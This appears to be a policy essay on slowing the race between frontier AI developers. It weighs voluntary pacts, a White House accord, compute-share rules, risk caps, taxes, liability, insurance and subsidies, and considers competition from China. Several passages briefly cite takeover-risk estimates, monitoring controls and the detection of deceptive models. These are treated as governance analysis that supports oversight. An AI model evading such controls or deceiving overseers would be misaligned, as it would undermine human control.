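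Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations, while Altman said the companies needn't wait for one. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that an exemption had already come up in Congress. The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, the head of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation and an antitrust exemption at once (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

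The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts whether competitors need special protection to coordinate a slower rollout. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. A company could, for example, describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask for a "business review letter" stating whether the department intends to challenge it. One respondent warned that if agencies accepted safety as a reason to suppress competition, they could come to accept many other social goals too. The government's general guidelines on cooperation between competitors date from 2000, and the agencies were revising them in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

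Much joint safety work may not need a change in the law. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing legal routes give companies more room to coordinate than the debate suggests. Sharing a method for detecting deceptive models is much easier to defend than agreeing on release dates. Unfortunately, an agreement on dates is more likely to slow the race.

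Even if antitrust law allows a pact to slow down, the pact may not last. In Gan's model, a developer that secretly finishes a month earlier than the common pace allows gains about 2.7% of its value, so each developer has a reason to cheat. But Gan's model lets developers choose their pace only once. If they can respond to each other, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a pact can survive when the danger is high enough and rivals detect cheating quickly. A government that sets the pace by law avoids the antitrust problem and can punish cheating.

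### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump instead chose voluntary controls. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

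- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks.
- A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees the results.

The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal duties and has no penalties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

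The accord puts no limit on speed, so in Gan's model each developer still gains as much from going faster. Audits could still lead developers to do more safety research. If every developer raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. It would fall further if they kept capability research at 50%, but they raise it to 75% because, once safety research has reduced the danger, another month of delay prevents less harm, while losing the prize is as bad as before.

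A fall of 21 percentage points would still be a big improvement, slightly more than one developer achieves by almost stopping. But the accord doesn't require a safety share of 25% or any other amount. Gan's model also can't show whether the audits would work.

Audits are also useful because nobody can enforce a speed limit without knowing what happens inside a company. An auditor with access to computing records could check both safety controls and the share of computing used for capability research. The accord or Amodei's embedded evaluators could therefore prepare for a common rule, although neither sets such a rule.

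### What a common rule could limit

The US government could choose from several common rules set out in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*:

- **A temporary pause.** Companies would have to use all their computing power to serve customers, so none would be left for training better models.
- **Minimum shares of computing power.** For example, 70% would go to customers and 25% to safety research that the company publishes. At most 5% would remain for capability research.
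- **Older models for research.** A company could use AI to develop AI only if the model it used had finished training at least nine months earlier.
- **A cap on risk.** Outside assessors would estimate the existential risk that each company creates, and the government would limit it to perhaps 1% a month.

These remedies differ in what a company can still gain by being fast. If a company may spend only 5% of its computing power on capability research, it can't get ahead by raising that share, but it can still buy more chips or use them better. A cap on risk lets a company move faster if it can show that doing so is safe. Developers would then compete partly on safety, because a safer design would let them move faster.

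This makes the risk cap the most attractive of these rules if the assessors are competent. The AI Futures Project prefers it for that reason, but says it could fail because companies would press the assessors for low estimates and a government could use a subjective risk score to punish a company it disliked. An auditor can check much more objectively whether 70% of computing power went to customers. As an example, the project estimates that the cap might reduce the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to around 40%, which would still be an enormous risk.

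The project recommends starting with simple rules and testing the harder ones in advance. A pilot of a 5% to 20% minimum for published safety research could start now. All of these rules depend on detecting violations, because every company still has a reason to break equal limits in secret.

### Sharing research findings

Developers would have less reason to race if a discovery helped their rivals as much as themselves. In Gan's idealised version of open source, every developer publishes its capability findings immediately and all of them work from the same technology, so none can get ahead. They also share the danger from each one's research equally, so each weighs all the danger it adds against its own gain. The developers then choose the same pace as under the common rule, without anyone imposing it.

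In practice, publication would fall short of this. A company that published after six months would have a six-month lead, and it could keep its most valuable work private. Foreign rivals and criminals could also read the findings, and releasing a model's weights is irreversible because people can copy them.

The AI Futures Project applies the same idea to safety research only. Safety research is hard to tell from capability research, so a company might label some capability work as safety to meet its minimum. If it has to publish the work, it funds any capability gain itself and gives the benefit to its competitors. But researchers may avoid testing the company's best models if publication would reveal how those models work. The project would therefore let companies withhold some work, with outside auditors deciding what qualifies.

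### A tax compared with a cap

A regulator can tax speed and let each firm choose its pace, or it can cap the pace directly. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman showed that when a regulator is unsure what firms would gain from an activity, the better choice between a tax and a cap depends on how sharply harm rises with that activity.

Suppose a bank's gain from offering its agent to another customer falls steadily from €100 for the first customer to nothing for the 100,000th. Each customer also causes €50 of harm to outsiders. A regulator could tax the bank €50 per customer or cap it at 50,000 customers, and either way the bank would serve 50,000.

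But suppose the regulator has underestimated the bank's gain by €30 per customer. Under the tax, the bank expands to 80,000 customers, which is good for society because each of them still produces more benefit than harm. The cap prevents this expansion and wastes €450,000. However, if having more than 60,000 agents could cause a bank run that costs society €10 million, the tax has let the bank exceed a dangerous number. The cap is then better if the chance of such a run is above 4.5%.

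The regulator has to estimate the harm to set either a cap or a tax, so uncertainty about its size doesn't by itself favour a cap. A cap is safer when a mistake could be disastrous and irreversible, while a tax is better when harm rises steadily, as with extra load on a website's servers. Taxes work poorly if firms disagree about the danger, because the most optimistic firm, which may be the most mistaken, expects to gain most from speed and is the most willing to pay.

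A tax would have to be huge to stop a race between developers. In Gan's baseline, it would have to take about 2.7% of a developer's value for each month earlier that the developer finished. Gan doesn't calculate this tax, but it follows from the figures for secretly breaking a pact. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. At that valuation, the tax would be about $37 billion per month gained. This shows only the rough scale, because a market valuation isn't the same as the stake in Gan's model. A tax on agents' transactions could be far smaller because the gains are smaller.

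### Liability and insurance

Suppose the bank's agent fails to show early repayment fees to 1,000 borrowers, who lose €900 each. They can claim €900,000 from the bank. The bank may then claim from the agent's developer, but software contracts often limit what the supplier must pay. If the limit is €200,000, the bank bears the other €700,000, even if only the developer could have fixed the fault. The bank then has a reason to choose its supplier carefully or demand a better contract, but the developer has only a weak reason to improve the agent.

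The law could let borrowers sue the developer directly. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product, but it covers harms such as injury, damaged property and lost data. Overpaying for a loan is a purely financial loss, so the borrowers would need another basis for their claim.

Liability deters poorly when the damage exceeds what the firm owns. Suppose a start-up with €2 million of assets runs an agent that has a 1% chance each year of causing €100 million of damage. The expected harm is €1 million a year, but the start-up can lose only €2 million, so its expected loss is €20,000 a year. It won't spend €100,000 a year to remove the danger, even though society would save ten times as much.

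Compulsory insurance can restore the incentive to take precautions. An insurer that has to cover the full €100 million would charge the start-up at least €1 million a year, but much less if the start-up removed the danger, so the €100,000 precaution would pay for itself. But the insurer needs to check whether the start-up took the precaution and has to estimate the risk, which is hard for new agents with little history of claims. House insurance works partly because few houses burn down at the same time, whereas an insurer whose customers all use the same AI model could face many losses at once.

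In the American nuclear industry, every operator must buy private insurance, and after a large accident at any plant, all operators must contribute to a common fund up to a limit. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to care about safety at its competitors' plants. A similar fund for AI developers would make them bear more of the shared risk, although the public would still have to cover losses above the limit.

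Insurance can't cover a permanent loss of human control, because no one could collect the payout afterward. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed adding punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophic. This would make developers pay in advance for harms too large to compensate, but courts would have to judge how close each accident came to disaster.

Even perfect liability leaves developers with some incentive to race. In Gan's model, making each developer count all the danger it adds to the group reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 33%, while a common rule reduces it to 5.8%. Developers would be more careful if they also had to count harm to the public, which the model leaves out, but they would still gain by taking business from one another.

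### Who pays for safety research

A government could subsidise safety research instead of penalising harm. Subsidies are easier for companies to accept, but somebody has to provide the computing power for the research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research.

In the baseline, a regulator can reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% by moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early in the takeoff period. Early research helps more because its findings protect every later month. The shift doesn't delay any capability, but customers lose about two average months' worth of the services they would otherwise get during that period.

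The calculation models one regulated developer with no rivals. When developers race, extra safety research makes them speed up, as happened with the audits. A subsidy can therefore make the race safer, but it doesn't remove the gain from being first. The government could remove that gain by paying only developers that kept to a slower pace, but it would have to offer about as much as the tax would take.

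Taking computing power from capability research delays the end of the takeoff period. Whether customers lose less this way than by giving up some services now depends largely on whether that computing power can serve them as soon as the period ends. If it can, they lose a lot with every month of delay, so giving up some services now is better for them. If it can't, slowing capability research is better for them.

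### Incumbents and China

Critics have good reason to ask who benefits from a slowdown. Under Gan's common rule, every developer slows down equally, so the leader keeps its lead. Karpf (2026, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*), a critic of technology companies, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Hanley and Rao (2026, in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*) go further and call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

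A company can profit from a rule and still be right that the rule is needed. Self-interest is a stronger objection to private pacts, where the companies that gain would also write the terms, than to rules set by an elected government. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* argues that democratic processes, not any single laboratory or company, should determine the pace of AI. Lobbying could still shape such rules, so whether newcomers can meet the limits matters more than who first proposed them.

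In Gan's model, two developers race less than three do. This result does not by itself justify letting large companies merge, because the model leaves out prices, customer choice and political power. A common rule also reduces the danger much more than removing one competitor does.

A harder objection is that a US rule doesn't bind Chinese developers, and if they overtake American ones, the US may lose its influence over safety. The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies are four to eight months ahead, and that if those companies stopped, China would need about a year to catch up. It argues that a US slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies learn from American models and could steal them. American developers could use the time to improve their security, and the government could relax the rule if China got too close.

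This is plausible for a short delay. But Gan's 69-month takeoff assumes that nobody outside the rule can catch up. If the common rule may delay the finish by at most 12 months, the best version reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to only 47%, which is much better than racing but still far above 5.8%. The largest gains therefore require an international agreement that each country can verify, which is much harder to get than a domestic law. If China's companies are closer or less dependent on American research than the AI Futures Project believes, even a 12-month delay may be too long.

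### What reaches banks and other deployers

Most of these proposals concern developers. A limit on capability research does nothing directly to a bank, which may do none. It might make better models arrive later, but the bank could still compete to put existing models to riskier uses. The remedies need different targets for deployers:

| Remedy | Does going faster still pay? | What it could change at a developer | What it could change at a bank |
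|---|---|---|---|
| One firm's restraint | Yes, for its rivals | Its own training and releases | Its own launch date |
| Voluntary pact | Yes, if the firm can cheat secretly | Shared limits on development, with antitrust risk | Shared launch dates, with the same risk |
| Audits | Yes | Safety controls | Permissions, logs and human review |
| Common rule | No, if the regulator can enforce it | Research share, age of models or risk | Number of customers, transfer totals or launch date |
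| Tax | No, if it is high enough | Computing power for capability research | Agents' transactions or early launches |
| Liability and insurance | Often, because the firm still takes business from rivals | Faults that victims can trace to the model | Losses to identifiable customers |
| Safety subsidy | Yes, unless it depends on slowing down | Safety research | Testing and fraud detection |
| Shared findings | No, if publication is complete and immediate | Capability research | Very little, since its main prize is customers |

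Liability is more useful against banks than against developers of the most powerful models. A bank has assets, a regulator and customers who can bring claims against it, and most of its agent's mistakes are small enough for it to repay. Where banks hurry mainly to win customers from each other, a common launch date would remove the advantage of going first. A financial regulator could impose one, but the date would also have to apply to technology companies that offer the same service. Otherwise, customers would use those companies' agents to move their savings while the banks waited.
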